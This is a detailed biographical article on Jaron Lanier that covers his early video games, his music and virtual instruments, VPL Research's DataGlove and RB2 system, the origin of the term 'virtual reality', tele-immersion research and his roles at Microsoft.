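# Jaron Lanier's career: VPL Research, virtual reality, Microsoft and his books

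## Early work in computing, video games and music

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, musician and author who founded VPL Research, which sold some of the first commercial virtual reality equipment. He has worked with Microsoft since 2006, and in 2014 he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade.

Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated 3D environment that surrounds users and responds to their movements. Lanier did not build the first such system. He came to the field in the early 1980s from mathematics courses and video games, and he brought a musician's idea of how a good tool should feel.

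### Education in New Mexico

Lanier grew up in Mesilla, a small town in southern New Mexico near New Mexico State University and the White Sands Missile Range. The county was among the poorest in the United States, but weapons programmes had brought in an unusual number of scientists and engineers. Lanier told the composer William Duckworth, in *A Virtual Conversation with Jaron Lanier* (2002), that the university had a fine mathematics department, one of the best early computer centres, and academics who liked having odd local children around. He started courses there at about 14. At first he dismissed computers as a crutch for people too weak for pure mathematics. A paid job in the mathematics department changed that, and he taught himself to program on punch cards.

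At 17 he left for an art school in New York State, flunked out, and played in Manhattan's experimental music scene until he went home for lack of money. The *Brief Biography of Jaron Lanier* on his website lists him as a student researcher at New Mexico State in 1979–80, on a project about digital graphical simulations for learning. The US National Science Foundation funded the project. This experience was soon marketable because few people had made interactive computer graphics of any kind.

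Lanier never earned a degree. The Sun, a magazine, reported this in a 2005 profile, and the Los Angeles Times' 2010 profile, *Jaron Lanier*, said he had little formal education. On his website he writes that selling goat milk and cheese from 1974 to 1978 paid for his "undergraduate education", which must mean the courses he left unfinished. In *Jaron Lanier*, a conversation with the composer and sound artist Charlie Morrow, he mentioned a period at Caltech. But in an interview transcript on Castmagic, he said he "wasn't officially a student" when he knew the physicist Richard Feynman, who taught there. His doctorates, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Franklin and Marshall College, are honorary.

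### Alien Garden, Moondust and Atari

Around 1980 Lanier drove to Santa Cruz, California, and tried again to live as a musician. When that wore him down, he took his résumé to a recruiter in nearby Silicon Valley. He told Duckworth that the offers paid astonishing sums, mostly for dull work, and that he chose the one from a new video game company. He spent about a year at the publisher Epyx, then worked freelance, specialising in sound. On his website he describes all of 1980–83 as independent game development, omitting Epyx.

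Epyx published *Alien Garden* in 1982 for Atari's home computers. Bernie DeKoven designed it, and Lanier and Robert Leyland programmed it. DeKoven and Lanier worked out the graphics together because the program had to fit into four kilobytes of memory. The player guides an embryonic creature through 20 generations in a scrolling landscape of crystal flowers. Of the 24 kinds of flower, some are food, some shrink or grow when the creature stings them, and others explode or kill on contact. The game comes without instructions on which is which, and the flowers' behaviour changes with every new game, so the player can learn only by touching them.

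Lanier designed *Moondust* himself and wrote it in 1982 in assembly language, a low-level programming language. Creative Software published it in 1983 for the Commodore 64 home computer. The player steers a spacewalker, Jose Scriabin, across a black screen and drops a seed. Flying over the seed smears it into a glittering trail of "moonjuice", and the aim is to cover a bullseye in the middle of the screen. The player also partly controls several coloured spaceships, which leave their own trails and spread the moonjuice further. The game has four modes, including one in which the seeds flee to the edge of the screen and another in which the spacewalker has no momentum and follows the joystick directly.

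The music in *Moondust* comes from the same movements. As the figures cross the trails and the moonjuice spreads, the program applies rules that change the harmony and rhythm, and the computer's sound chip plays the result at once. The player therefore influences the music without choosing individual notes. According to Kill Screen, a magazine about games and culture, if the hero, Scriabin, stops, the surges of light stop too and the music falls back into a static, monotonous pattern. He is named after the Russian composer Alexander Scriabin, who associated musical notes with colours and planned works for several senses together. A 1984 review in the magazine *Video Games*, quoted by Kill Screen, called *Moondust* "a game of abstracts with virtually no resemblance to anything before it".

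The record supports calling *Moondust* one of the first art video games, though Lanier's website says it "is generally regarded as the first art video game". Two earlier works were described in similar terms. DeKoven called *Alien Garden*, which Lanier had helped to program a year before *Moondust*, a kind of art game. The artist Jane Veeder made *Warpitout*, an arcade piece that she called an artistic video game, for the 1982 meeting of SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference. Old School Gamer Magazine repeated the website's claim but dated *Moondust* to 1982 and called its designer "Jason Lanier", so it adds little support. *Moondust* did receive early recognition when the Corcoran Gallery of Art in Washington exhibited it in 1983. The website also calls it the first interactive music publication, but Lanier told Duckworth that this claim came from a review in the *Computer Music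 Journal* and that he did not know whether it was true.

Lanier next worked at Atari's research laboratory, in 1983–84 according to his website. Interviewers have tended to conflate this job with his games. Skovholt (2014), in *The Professor was there*, wrote that music and video games had led Lanier to Atari, and Duckworth asked him whether he had started out by programming games for the company. Lanier answered with the story of the start-up and did not describe the laboratory. *Alien Garden* ran on Atari machines, but Epyx published it, and *Moondust* was for a competitor's computer. At Atari he met Thomas Zimmerman, the inventor of a glove that measured finger movements, and the two later formed VPL Research. Atari broke up in 1984 and Lanier lost his job, which gave him time for his own projects. Sales of *Moondust* had already given him money to build VR equipment with friends in a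 garage.

### Virtual reality before Lanier

The idea was then almost twenty years old. In 1965 the American computer scientist Ivan Sutherland published a short paper, *The Ultimate Display*, that treated the computer screen as a window onto a world whose laws the programmer could choose. He wanted displays to engage touch and hearing as well as sight. He imagined that the ultimate display would be a room in which a computer controlled matter, so that a chair displayed there would be good enough to sit in.

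Three years later Sutherland described a working head-mounted display, a headset with a screen for each eye. A sensor measures the position and direction of the head. The computer works out what each eye would see from there and draws two slightly different pictures, which the brain combines into one scene with depth. If the computer does this fast enough, the scene appears to stay still while the wearer looks around it. Sutherland's headset used two miniature television tubes, and one version tracked the head with a mechanical arm that hung from the ceiling. The headset showed simple outlines of objects that appeared to float in the real room.

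Flight simulators had meanwhile shown trainee pilots artificial views for decades, first with film or a camera moving over a model landscape, and later with computer graphics. Sutherland entered that business in 1968 with his colleague David Evans. A simulator's picture usually responded to the aircraft's controls rather than to the pilot's head movements. The US Air Force combined the two approaches. Its engineer Thomas Furness had worked on helmet displays for pilots since the 1960s, and by 1982 his group had a simulator that surrounded the pilot with a computer-drawn view of terrain and threats.

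NASA's best-known virtual reality work overlapped with Lanier's. In the mid-1980s its Ames Research Center in California built a much cheaper headset, and Scott Fisher, who had also been at Atari's laboratory, joined the project. Fisher later described the equipment in *The Electronic Musician*. It consisted of headphones, a helmet with a small screen for each eye, and a glove that moved a pair of "video hands". By the end of the decade about 20 groups were building virtual realities, according to the introduction to Whole Earth Review's *An Interview with Jaron Lanier*. Undark quotes Lanier as writing in his memoir that VR came from "a long parade of scientists and entrepreneurs".

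Lanier told the podcaster Kent Bye, in *Jaron Lanier's Journey into VR*, that he learned of Sutherland's headset in the mid-1970s from a journal in a library, and was so excited that he ran out and showed the article to strangers in the street. His mother had died when he was nine, and he described himself as a teenager who found other people almost unreachable. Sutherland's headset served one person at a time, but Lanier wanted several people to be inside the same world, communicating in ways that talking did not allow. He gave this account some forty years after the event, but in an interview that Skovholt dates to 1988, he already hoped that VR would expand communication as the telephone had.

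### Music

Lanier's mother was a pianist, and the first unusual instrument he played was the zither she had brought from Vienna. He next took up the shakuhachi, a Japanese bamboo flute, which he later studied in Japan. As a teenager he hitchhiked to Mexico City to meet Conlon Nancarrow, an American composer who wrote for mechanical player pianos because no human could perform his rhythms. In New York in 1978 he joined Morrow's weekly ocarina orchestra, which improvised on small clay flutes.

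Lanier continued to collect and play musical instruments, chiefly wind and string instruments from Asia. He told Duckworth in 2002 that he had about 1,000 instruments, and The Sun reported about 1,300 in 2005. The instruments on his album *Instruments of Change* (1994) include the khaen, a bamboo mouth organ from Laos and Thailand; the suling, an Indonesian flute; and the esraj, a bowed string instrument from Bengal.

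Lanier first performed *The Sound of One Hand* on 28–30 July 1992 at SIGGRAPH in Chicago. He explains in *Virtual Reality and music* that he improvised it live on instruments that existed only in a virtual world. He wore a head-mounted display and a single DataGlove, VPL's glove for measuring the hand, while the audience watched a projection of what he saw. In his programme note for the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, *The Sound of One Hand* (1994), he recalled that he had begun to design and practise the piece only a month before the performance.

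The first instrument, the Rhythm Gimbal, is a set of nested rings like a gyroscope. Lanier sets out the mechanism in *Virtual Instrumentation*:

- At rest the rings are white and silent. When the player picks them up and moves them, they rub against each other and sound.
- Each ring passes its spin to the ring outside it, so the motion becomes complicated. Beads on the rings collide.
- The collisions fling invisible markers through two orderings of notes, the circle of fifths (which puts closely related notes side by side) and the harmonic series (the overtones above a note).
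- A note enters the harmony when both kinds of marker reach it at about the same time.

A slow twist tends to give closely related notes, and a hard spin gives dissonance. Lanier could not reliably play a particular chord, but he could influence when the chords changed and how sharply. *Moondust* had worked in much the same way. Lanier's favourite setting of the Gimbal reminded him partly of late Scriabin.

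He also played the CyberXylo, a set of keys with a mallet that keeps spinning after the player lets go, and the Cybersax, whose keys follow the player's fingers and allow two melodies at once. Every note came from the movement of his hand, not from stored sequences. He was pleased that the headset left him exposed, because thousands of people could watch him twist about while he could not see them. At one performance he got lost in his own virtual world. In the Los Angeles Times, the critic Mark Swed (1994) called this an absolutely new way of playing music.

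In later concerts, his group Chromatophoria used real instruments as interfaces to a virtual world, according to the Digital Art Archive. At a Cooper Union concert in New York, reviewed in The Cyber Scene (1999), sensors on a Chinese zither, a khaen, a computer-linked piano and other instruments controlled 3D images on a large screen. He also wrote for conventional ensembles. The St. Paul Chamber Orchestra commissioned his symphony *Mirror/Storm* (1998). *Symphony for Amelia*, a choral work about the poet Amelia Lanier, a contemporary of Shakespeare, premiered at the Bach Festival in Winter Park, Florida, in October 2010. More recently he has played with Jon Batiste, T Bone Burnett and Philip Glass. He told Morrow that he had stopped releasing his own music because he could not find a way to do so that suited him.

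### Instruments as a model for the interface

At about 11 Lanier built a theremin, an electronic instrument played by moving the hands near it without touching it. He wired it to an old television he had turned into a crude oscilloscope and projected the curves onto a bed sheet to make a Halloween haunted house, but no children came. He now regards the theremin as close to a VR device, and told Morrow that he sometimes feels he already had his career in that one project.

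Building on such experiences, Lanier argued to Bye that if computers are tools that help people think, their designers should study musical instruments, the most expressive tools anyone has made. He objects to listening tests in which an audience behind a screen cannot tell a Stradivarius from an ordinary violin, because a good player can make either sound good. He thinks the fine violin differs in how it responds to the player, which these tests don't measure. He complains that VR developers have made the same mistake by putting great effort into the display and too little into subtle input from the user. In *Virtual Instrumentation*, he judges an instrument by whether a player can become "infinitely more sensitive" to it through practice.

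He doubts that software meets this standard easily, because a program can offer only what its author thought to include, whereas a piano has no built-in idea of a note and simply vibrates when struck. His usual example is MIDI, the 1983 standard for exchanging notes between computers and electronic instruments. It suits keyboards, where a key is either down or up, but handles the sliding pitch of a singer or saxophonist badly. Kill Screen presents *Moondust* as an attempt to stretch those limits, but Lanier wrote the game before MIDI came out. *The Sound of One Hand* is open to his own objection, because its programmer built a rule about music into the CyberXylo, which takes its notes from the Gimbal's current harmony and so cannot play a wrong one. Lanier thought designers could overcome the problem, and gave as an example the Gimbal, whose behaviour he had to learn by practice.

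The same wish for immediate response drew him to visual programming languages, in which the programmer arranges and connects pictures instead of typing code. He made *The Sound of One Hand* in one of these, Body Electric, which his VPL colleague Chuck Blanchard had mainly designed. The user connects diagrams that control the virtual world and sees the effect at once. Ordinary programming involves writing code, running it and then correcting it, which in VR means taking the headset off each time. Lanier told Bye that he had dreamed since childhood of something like a clarinet or violin that would create a whole world as one played it. He said VPL made several partial versions, but none had the range he wanted, and the company was too busy to document them properly in journals.

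## VPL Research and the term "virtual reality"

Lanier's garage project was a company by 1985. On 1 June of that year, Thomas Zimmerman signed over the rights to the sensor in his glove to VPL Research. VR & AR Wiki's *Data glove* dates the two men's meeting to 1984, while the trade publication Tech Monitor put the company's founding in the late 1980s, which is too late. Sources also disagree about who founded VPL. The company's exhibitor entry for the 1990 SIGGRAPH conference, kept in ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives' *VPL Research Inc*, lists Lanier, the chief executive, and Jean-Jacques Grimaud, the president, as the founders. The wiki names Lanier and Zimmerman.

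VPL was still small in 1989, when the writer John Perry Barlow visited and found that he could get to know every employee in an afternoon. In EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*, he described VPL's plan as building the most powerful simulations possible, whatever the hardware cost, and selling the by-products, the first of which was the glove, at ever lower prices.

### How the DataGlove works

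According to Barlow, Zimmerman had always wanted to play air guitar for real. In 1982 he applied for a patent, *Optical flex sensor*, which describes a flexible tube with a light at one end and a light detector at the other. When the tube is straight, the light travels directly to the detector. As the tube bends, more of the light that arrives has bounced off the inner wall, and less light arrives overall. The detector's electrical resistance changes with the amount of light, so it indicates how much the tube is bent. Black rubber tubing and aluminium spray paint were good enough materials.

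The Sayre Glove, made in Chicago in the 1970s, had already used this principle, with flexible tubes that had a light source and a photocell, according to History of Information. People mainly used it to control sets of sliders.

Fingers can bend backwards a little, and a tube dims in the same way in both directions, so the computer could mistake an overstretched finger for a slightly curled one. Harvill, Zimmerman and Grimaud solved this in *Motion sensor which produces an asymmetrical signal in response to symmetrical movement* by using an optical fibre, a thin strand that keeps light inside by reflecting it off its own boundary. They scratched or notched the upper side of the fibre over each joint. When the finger curls towards the palm, light escapes through the damaged surface, while bending the other way causes no extra loss. Less light at the far end therefore means a more tightly curled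 finger.

The fibres measure the shape of the hand but not its position in the room, so VPL bought a magnetic tracker made by Polhemus. A fixed source in the room emits a magnetic field, which a small sensor on the back of the glove detects. The system uses the sensor's signal to calculate where the hand is and how far it has tilted, turned and rolled. For a later version, VPL Research's *DATAGLOVE MODEL 4* promised up to 160 samples a second, with 12 bits for each joint, or 4,096 possible values.

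Zimmerman, Lanier and colleagues presented the glove in *A hand gesture interface device* (1987) at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. VPL put it on sale the same year, according to the wiki. NASA's virtual reality group, whose "video hands" Scott Fisher described, used VPL's glove. VPL extended the idea to the DataSuit, a stretch garment with sensors for the arms, legs and trunk and pressure sensors in the sandals.

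### One fist, two people

RB2, short for Reality Built for Two, combined the glove with VPL's head-mounted display, the EyePhone. Blanchard, Lasko-Harvill and Jones (1990), in *What's New in Reality Built for Two*, all VPL staff, called it the first virtual reality system to hold more than one person at a time. They set out the hardware and software in enough detail to follow a single gesture through it. When a user clenches a fist:

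1. The fibres over the finger joints lose light, and the magnetic tracker supplies the position and angle of the hand.
2. The readings go to a Macintosh II. There Body Electric, VPL's visual programming language, converts them into the pose of a virtual hand.
3. The Macintosh sends the new pose over Ethernet, a local computer network, to two Silicon Graphics computers, one for each eye.
4. On each of these a program called Isaac redraws the scene from that eye's viewpoint, using polygons with smooth shading.
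5. Two liquid-crystal screens in the EyePhone show the two pictures, and the user sees a clenched hand in the right part of the virtual world.

A second tracker, on top of the EyePhone, follows the head.

Most of the designer's work lay in the second step. *Method and system for generating objects for a multi-person virtual world* (Lanier, Grimaud and colleagues, 1996), a patent that VPL first applied for in June 1990, describes a network of connected units on the Macintosh screen. Input units bring in sensor readings, function units do arithmetic on them, and each output unit sets one coordinate or angle of a point in the world. The points form a hierarchy. If a finger's points depend on a point at the wrist, moving the wrist also moves the finger, so the designer need not program that motion separately. The designer could also deliberately make virtual movement differ from real movement,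 so that the same gesture might carry the user across a large distance or make a fine adjustment.

A second user has their own glove, headset and pair of display processors. Both users' sensors feed the same model of the world. When the first user makes a fist, the Macintosh sends the changed values to all four processors, and the second user's pair draws the fist from the second user's viewpoint. Sending only the changes, instead of whole pictures, keeps network traffic low and, in principle, allows the users to be far apart. VPL had worked on compressing the data for ordinary telephone lines, but in 1990 it still relied mainly on Ethernet.

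Users did not have to look human, or like themselves. Kevin Kelly, who edited Whole Earth Review, saw two people in body suits share a triangular room with the logo of the telephone company Pacific Bell in one corner. One person grabbed a cluster of small coloured triangles that was buzzing about and pulled it away, and the other, who appeared as a computer-drawn woman called Joan, saw this happen. Barlow learned that people who played tag in RB2 sometimes hid inside the other player's head.

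### The launch and the picture

VPL had prepared that room for its first public demonstration. Blanchard and colleagues, who worked at VPL, date the launch to 7 June 1989. Bricken (1990), in *Virtual Reality*, gives 6 June, which he calls "VR Day", when VPL and the software company Autodesk showed their systems at separate trade shows. William Bricken was well placed to know because he had worked on Autodesk's system, but VPL's staff are the better authority on their own event. The patent on the shared world also fits their date. VPL applied for it on 7 June 1990, and US law then gave inventors one year from an invention's first public use to apply.

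Kelly tried the first EyePhone from a production line that could make one a day. He had thought NASA's single-colour wire-frame worlds were the state of the art, so the full colour and shaded, curved surfaces surprised him. In *Right Before My Eyes* (Kelly, 1989), he judged the pictures "far from photographic quality" but complete in the way that a Disney cartoon is. They looked like ordinary computer animation on the monitors outside. Inside the headset they were fuzzier and the colours cruder, and he compared them to a small colour television past its best. The heavy headset left a line across his forehead. It could be adjusted only a little, and because his eyes do not align well, he had to strain to see depth.

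The speed with which Lanier could make a world won him over. In about two hours, Lanier used VPL's modelling program Swivel 3D to draw a patterned floor, flames, giant ferns and chalk pedestals topped with rubies. Then he put on the headset, crawled about, and found that he could float between the layers of the floor, which nobody had planned. A later visitor discovered another unplanned feature when she found that the pedestals were hollow and that she could look up at the rubies from underneath.

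Barlow tried the EyePhone and DataGlove at Autodesk, which ran them on a cheaper personal computer. His virtual hand passed through a book on a shelf, and he had to make a fist inside the book to grab it. When he changed his grip, the hand vanished for about a tenth of a second and reappeared in the new shape. He found the experience thoroughly disembodied.

In the interview that follows Kelly's report, Lanier spoke of gloves that let the wearer feel virtual objects and glasses that sensed facial expressions, though he added that it was too early to say exactly what the equipment would be. The RB2 that Blanchard and colleagues described a year later had neither feature.

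### Prices and the Power Glove

There is little contemporary evidence of VPL's prices. Barlow wrote in late 1989 that a VPL system cost in the "middle hundreds of thousands" of dollars, and in the same piece he mentioned half a million dollars' worth of equipment. The blog VRtifacts gives about $250,000 for a full system with computers and $9,400 for a standard EyePhone. The wiki gives about $10,000 for a complete DataGlove. Barlow's estimate is stronger evidence because he made it at the time, and the lower total could be for one user instead of two. The glove and headset were a small part of the total cost under either estimate. By comparison, Autodesk was aiming at customers with $15,000 and a personal computer.

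The toy company Mattel licensed VPL's glove technology for the Power Glove, a controller for the Nintendo Entertainment System that went on sale in 1989 for about $85. According to History of Information's *Zimmerman & Lanier Develop the DataGlove, a Hand Gesture Interface Device*, the Power Glove tracked the hand with ultrasound instead of magnetism. The tracking was crude, and the glove had buttons on the back. VRtifacts reports sales of 1.3 million. Hobbyists later took out the bend sensors and built their own data gloves.

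The licence also brought legal trouble. By the end of 1989 VPL was in court with AGE, a group of New York toy developers, over rights to the Power Glove, and had just settled a separate suit with Stanford University. The patent on Zimmerman's sensor had also lapsed in September 1989, shortly before the Power Glove's first Christmas, because VPL had not paid a maintenance fee. The patent office turned down VPL's first request to reinstate it but later accepted the late payment.

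### Who made what

Press coverage centred on Lanier, but the patents and papers credit a wider group. Zimmerman invented the original glove and its flex sensor. Young Harvill devised the scratched fibre, although Zimmerman and Grimaud share that patent with him. Harvill also wrote Swivel 3D. According to VR & AR Wiki's *VPL Research*, he created it in his spare time to make computer art and joined the staff after licensing it to the company.

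Barlow credits Body Electric jointly to Lanier and Chuck Blanchard, its main designer. Lanier is the first-named inventor on a patent for its visual programming method, and his co-inventors include Ann Lasko-Harvill. She was also the lead author of a 1988 paper on the step from DataGlove to DataSuit. Lasko-Harvill and Grimaud, who ran the company, are inventors on the patent for shared worlds.

RB2 has no single inventor. *Reality built for two* (Blanchard, Burgess and colleagues, 1990), the conference paper that introduced it to researchers, lists seven names alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed most. The shared-world patent also names seven people, with Lanier first. He can fairly take credit for the company, some of the software and the idea that virtual reality should be a place to meet other people. Zimmerman and Harvill developed the glove that made VPL well known.

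### The origin of "virtual reality"

Lanier's website says in one place that he coined the term "virtual reality" and in another that he "coined or popularized" it. Microsoft, his later employer, has said he "probably coined" it.

The phrase "virtual reality" is older than VPL. The French dramatist Antonin Artaud wrote of the "réalité virtuelle" of the theatre in the 1930s, in an essay he included in *The Theatre and Its Double* (1938). He meant the illusory world of characters, objects and images on a stage, which he compared with the symbols of alchemy. An English translation appeared in 1958. The Australian writer Damien Broderick used the phrase in a science fiction novel, *The Judas Mandala* (1982), three years before VPL was incorporated. Lanier may have arrived at it without knowing of either use.

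When Adam Heilbrun asked him to explain "virtual" in a 1989 interview, Lanier called the word "too tech-y" but said nothing better had come along. He used it to mean something that exists only as an electronic representation. He had considered "Shared Dream" and "Telereality". He preferred "virtual" to "artificial", the word the computer artist Myron Krueger had chosen for his responsive environments. Lanier thought the main competitor, the novelist William Gibson's "cyberspace", was dreadful.

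In 1989 Lanier's term was not yet standard. Kelly introduced him as a visionary of cyberspace, "or, as he prefers to call it", virtual reality. At Autodesk, the programmer Eric Gullichsen had registered "cyberspace" as a company trademark, and Gibson retaliated by applying to register the name "Eric Gullichsen". Yet a year later Bricken, who had left Autodesk for the University of Washington, was writing about "virtual reality" and VR Day. There is a strong case that Lanier popularised the term, because he attached it to equipment that people could buy and try on, and former competitors adopted it. He coined it only in the sense that he gave the name to this technology.

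### The end of VPL

VPL gave Thomson-CSF Ventures, the investment arm of a French defence electronics group, security over Zimmerman's and Harvill's patents on 7 May 1992, according to the patents' ownership records. That date casts doubt on the many accounts that say VPL went bankrupt in 1990. One of them, *VPL Research* on the VR & AR Wiki, says the company pledged more than 20 patents as collateral during Chapter 11 proceedings, the form of US bankruptcy in which a firm keeps trading while it reorganises its debts. VPL exhibited at SIGGRAPH in 1990 and 1991, and in 1991 it released a faster RB2, a high-resolution EyePhone and a new tracking system, but a company in Chapter 11 could also have done that.

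VPL then failed to repay loans of about $1 million. Tech Monitor, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Thomson had obtained the rights to around 20 patents and patent applications. It blamed poor management and disorganised research rather than a lack of demand, and said attempts to find other investors had failed. Hilary McLellan, of the newsletter publisher Meckler, reported that Thomson had also dismissed most of the staff, including Lanier.

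Grimaud disputed the news in a letter to the newsletter Virtual Reality Report dated 5 February 1993. Koopman (1993) reposted the letter online in *VPL's new address*. Grimaud wrote that VPL was "very much alive". He said it had moved to cheaper offices in Palo Alto in December, was still shipping gloves and headsets, and still controlled its patents. On 1 February, shareholders including Lanier, Zimmerman, Harvill and Thomson had unanimously re-elected the board, and he remained president and chief executive.

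The ownership records help reconcile the two versions. Thomson held a security interest, which is a creditor's claim on property that still belongs to someone else. VPL remained the legal owner, and the patent office granted it the shared-world patent as late as December 1996. Grimaud was right about ownership, but "control" is more doubtful, because a lender with an unpaid loan and a claim on the whole portfolio could largely decide what happened to it. VPL also appears to have kept trading, since it advertised the DataGlove Model 4 from the Palo Alto address.

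Some accounts instead say that VPL went bankrupt in 1993, which could only have happened after Grimaud's letter. The ownership records show the patents passing directly from VPL to its successor, with no bankruptcy trustee in between. That does not rule out a filing, but without a court record the date is unconfirmed.

Lanier's departure is just as hard to date. The 1990 SIGGRAPH entry still lists him as chief executive. If Thomson dismissed him after the default, he left between May 1992 and early 1993, and he kept his shares. He started a company called Domain Simulations with Walter Fischer and three other former employees to work on virtual reality software.

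In March 1997 VPL transferred its patents to VPL Newco, and Thomson released its claim the following month. VPL Newco transferred the patents to the computer maker Sun Microsystems on 7 October 1997. The deal is usually dated to 1998 because it was publicly announced that year. Sun's *Key Messages for VPL announcement* (1998), a draft of the announcement that Lanier keeps on his website, says that Sun bought the worldwide rights to more than a dozen key patents, along with other technical assets, from Thomson-CSF and Greenleaf Medical. Greenleaf had licensed VPL's technology since 1988 to make medical products. According to Sun, Greenleaf looked after the patents and other assets from 1992 to 1997, which seems to conflict with Grimaud's assurance that VPL still controlled them.

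Sun wanted the patents for Java 3D, its software for three-dimensional graphics over networks, and it already employed Ivan Sutherland. Sun did not disclose the price. Lanier, by then the lead scientist of the National Tele-immersion Initiative, welcomed the purchase.

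## Tele-immersion research and the move to Microsoft

In 1997 Lanier became chief scientist of Advanced Network and Services, a nonprofit research organisation in Armonk, New York. The figures in VPL's shared worlds had copied people's movements but looked like cartoons. He now wanted people hundreds of miles apart to see each other as they really looked, at life size and in three dimensions. Tele-immersion does this by capturing people in 3D and sending the result over a network, so that they seem to share a room.

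### Internet2 and Lanier's title

Internet2 is a consortium, mostly of American universities and research institutions, that develops advanced networks. Its main network, Abilene, started in 1998 and carried 2.3 gigabits per second between its major nodes. In *Virtually There*, an article for Scientific American, Lanier (2001) explained that no existing application needed a network that good, so the engineers had nothing to test it with. Allan Weis, who ran Advanced Network and Services, proposed testing it with tele-immersion, which sends a lot of data and tolerates very little delay. A network that could support tele-immersion could probably support anything else. Weis asked Lanier to be lead scientist of a new research coalition, the National Tele-immersion Initiative.

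Lanier was chief scientist of Advanced Network and Services from 1997 to 2001 and lead scientist of the Initiative from 1997 to 2000, according to his website. Some biographies wrongly call him the chief scientist of Internet2, probably because Advanced Network and Services housed Internet2's engineering office.

The Initiative's main university partners were the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the University of Pennsylvania and Brown University. *Tele-immersion* (Ditlea, 2001) also lists Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, the University of Southern California, the University of Illinois at Chicago and the Naval Postgraduate School.

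Much of the technology came from these universities. Henry Fuchs of Chapel Hill had proposed in 1993 that a "sea of cameras" could measure a room in 3D. Ruzena Bajcsy and Kostas Daniilidis at Pennsylvania built the version that worked in real time, and the Chapel Hill team turned its measurements into realistic pictures. Lanier directed the effort, with a small staff in Armonk and a budget for grants to the universities. *Tele-immersion Portal* (2001), the project's technical summary, lists five authors, including Sadagic and Towles but not Lanier.

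### The demonstration of May 2000

On 9 May 2000, about a dozen guests at Chapel Hill took turns sitting in a cubicle. Two of its walls seemed to open onto other offices, one in Armonk and one in Philadelphia, with a researcher at a desk in each.

An ordinary video camera shows a person from one position only. In tele-immersion the viewer can lean sideways and see the remote person from a new angle, so the computers need a 3D model of that person and must keep updating it. The system worked as follows:

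1. Seven digital cameras in an arc filmed the seated person. They covered a space of about 1 × 1 × 0.5 metres.
2. The cameras worked in overlapping groups of three. When a feature such as a fold in a sweater appeared in several views, software compared the angles to work out its position. Five PCs with four processors each turned these measurements into a cloud of 3D points.
3. The points travelled over Internet2 to Chapel Hill.
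4. A tracker on the viewer's head sensed infrared lights in the ceiling, which gave the head's position and direction.
5. A Silicon Graphics computer drew the remote scene from the viewpoint of each eye.
6. A pair of projectors for each wall showed the two pictures in differently polarised light, and the viewer's glasses let one picture through to each eye.

The second step fails on a blank wall, a plain T-shirt or a forehead, which have no features for the cameras to match. Chapel Hill's remedy was "imperceptible structured light", in which a lamp adds features to the surface by projecting patterns that change too fast for people to notice but that a synchronised camera can pick up. It is unclear how far the demonstration depended on this technique. MIT Technology Review's *Meeting the Future* (2000) describes two extra cameras that read such patterns, whereas Ditlea wrote that the team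 was still exploring the technique.

The system was far too slow for natural conversation. It produced only two or three frames a second, and Lanier said motion starts to look continuous at about 12.5. The delay reached one second, but he thought some responses needed to arrive within 30 to 50 milliseconds to avoid fatigue, disorientation and sometimes nausea. Light in an optical fibre takes 25 to 50 milliseconds to cross the United States, so even infinitely fast computers would have had to predict users' movements. This was partly why all the test sites were on the East Coast.

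Sending the image of one person at a desk, without the room, took about 20 megabits per second at two frames a second, with peaks of 80 megabits per second. VPL's system had needed far less bandwidth because it sent only movements. Miscalculated points drifted through the picture like confetti. Only Chapel Hill had the immersive display, so the researchers in Armonk and Philadelphia did not see the guests the same way.

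Even so, Lanier called the experience an incomparable delight. Sadagic and colleagues reported that users usually forgave the confetti because the other person seemed to be sitting across the desk. They thought this happened because the picture changed to match users' head movements, but acknowledged that they had not yet run user studies.

A second demonstration, in October, had less confetti and ran faster. Robert Zeleznik of Brown, who was in Armonk, put a simulated miniature office on the desk between himself and Lanier. The two rearranged its walls and furniture with simulated laser pointers as they talked. Pennsylvania and Chapel Hill later gave a large public demonstration in Baltimore. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center supplied extra computing power for it, according to Penn Today's *Tele-Immersion System Is First 'Network Computer'*.

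Lanier estimated in 2001 that tele-immersion was about 100 times too expensive to compete with other ways of communicating. He expected limited use in about five years and widespread use in around ten. That forecast was wrong. When the Covid-19 pandemic moved office work online in 2020, people met over two-dimensional video calls.

### Eyematic, Silicon Graphics and the four start-ups

Lanier was also chief scientist of Eyematic Interfaces, a Los Angeles start-up, from 1999 to 2002. Eyematic's software recognised facial features, and the tele-immersion team used similar recognition to devote more computing power to faces. He then continued his tele-immersion research as a visiting scientist at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. His website dates this position to 2001–04 in one place and 2003–05 in another.

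Lanier's biographies often say he was "a founder or principal" of four start-ups that now belong to Oracle, Adobe, Google and Pfizer. His website gives enough of the start-ups' history to check what this means.

| Owner named | Start-up | Lanier's role | Connection to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | VPL Research | Founder and chief executive | Sun bought VPL's patents and technical assets, and Oracle later bought Sun |
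| Adobe | Paracomp | Founder of VPL, which spun it off | Paracomp merged into Macromedia, which merged with Adobe |
| Google | Eyematic Interfaces | Chief scientist | Eyematic became Nevengineering, which Google bought |
| Pfizer | Medical Media Systems | Founder of VPL, which spun it off | It became M2S, which Pfizer and the insurer AIG controlled |

VPL is the only one of the four companies that Lanier clearly founded himself. "Principal" fits his job at Eyematic, but the website does not list a post for him at either spin-off. "Owned" is too strong for Oracle, since Sun bought VPL's assets and not the company. Apart from the sale to Sun, these histories come from Lanier's account.

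### Posts at Microsoft

Lanier went to Microsoft in 2006 as Scholar at Large at Live Labs, a research group that worked on internet products. In 2009 he became an Interdisciplinary Scientist at Microsoft Research. He seems to have been more closely tied to the company in this second post. Around the publication of his first book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he wrote on his website that he had had "the Microsoft gig" for about half a year and had never had a job with a "real company" before, though he had worked for Atari in the 1980s.

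Lanier's current title is Prime Unifying Scientist. Placed after the name of his department, the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, it abbreviates to "Octopus". According to Microsoft's profile of him, the joke refers to his fascination with the nervous systems of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid.

The date of this appointment is uncertain. According to UX Magazine, he has held the post since 2016, but Kevin Scott became Microsoft's chief technology officer only in January 2017 (Darrow, 2017, *Microsoft Tapped This Exec To Help its $26 Billion LinkedIn Bet*). If the post dates from Scott's appointment, 2016 is slightly too early. Lanier had the title by 2019, when it appeared in his Gray Area Festival biography. Microsoft's undated profile still listed him in the post in late 2026.

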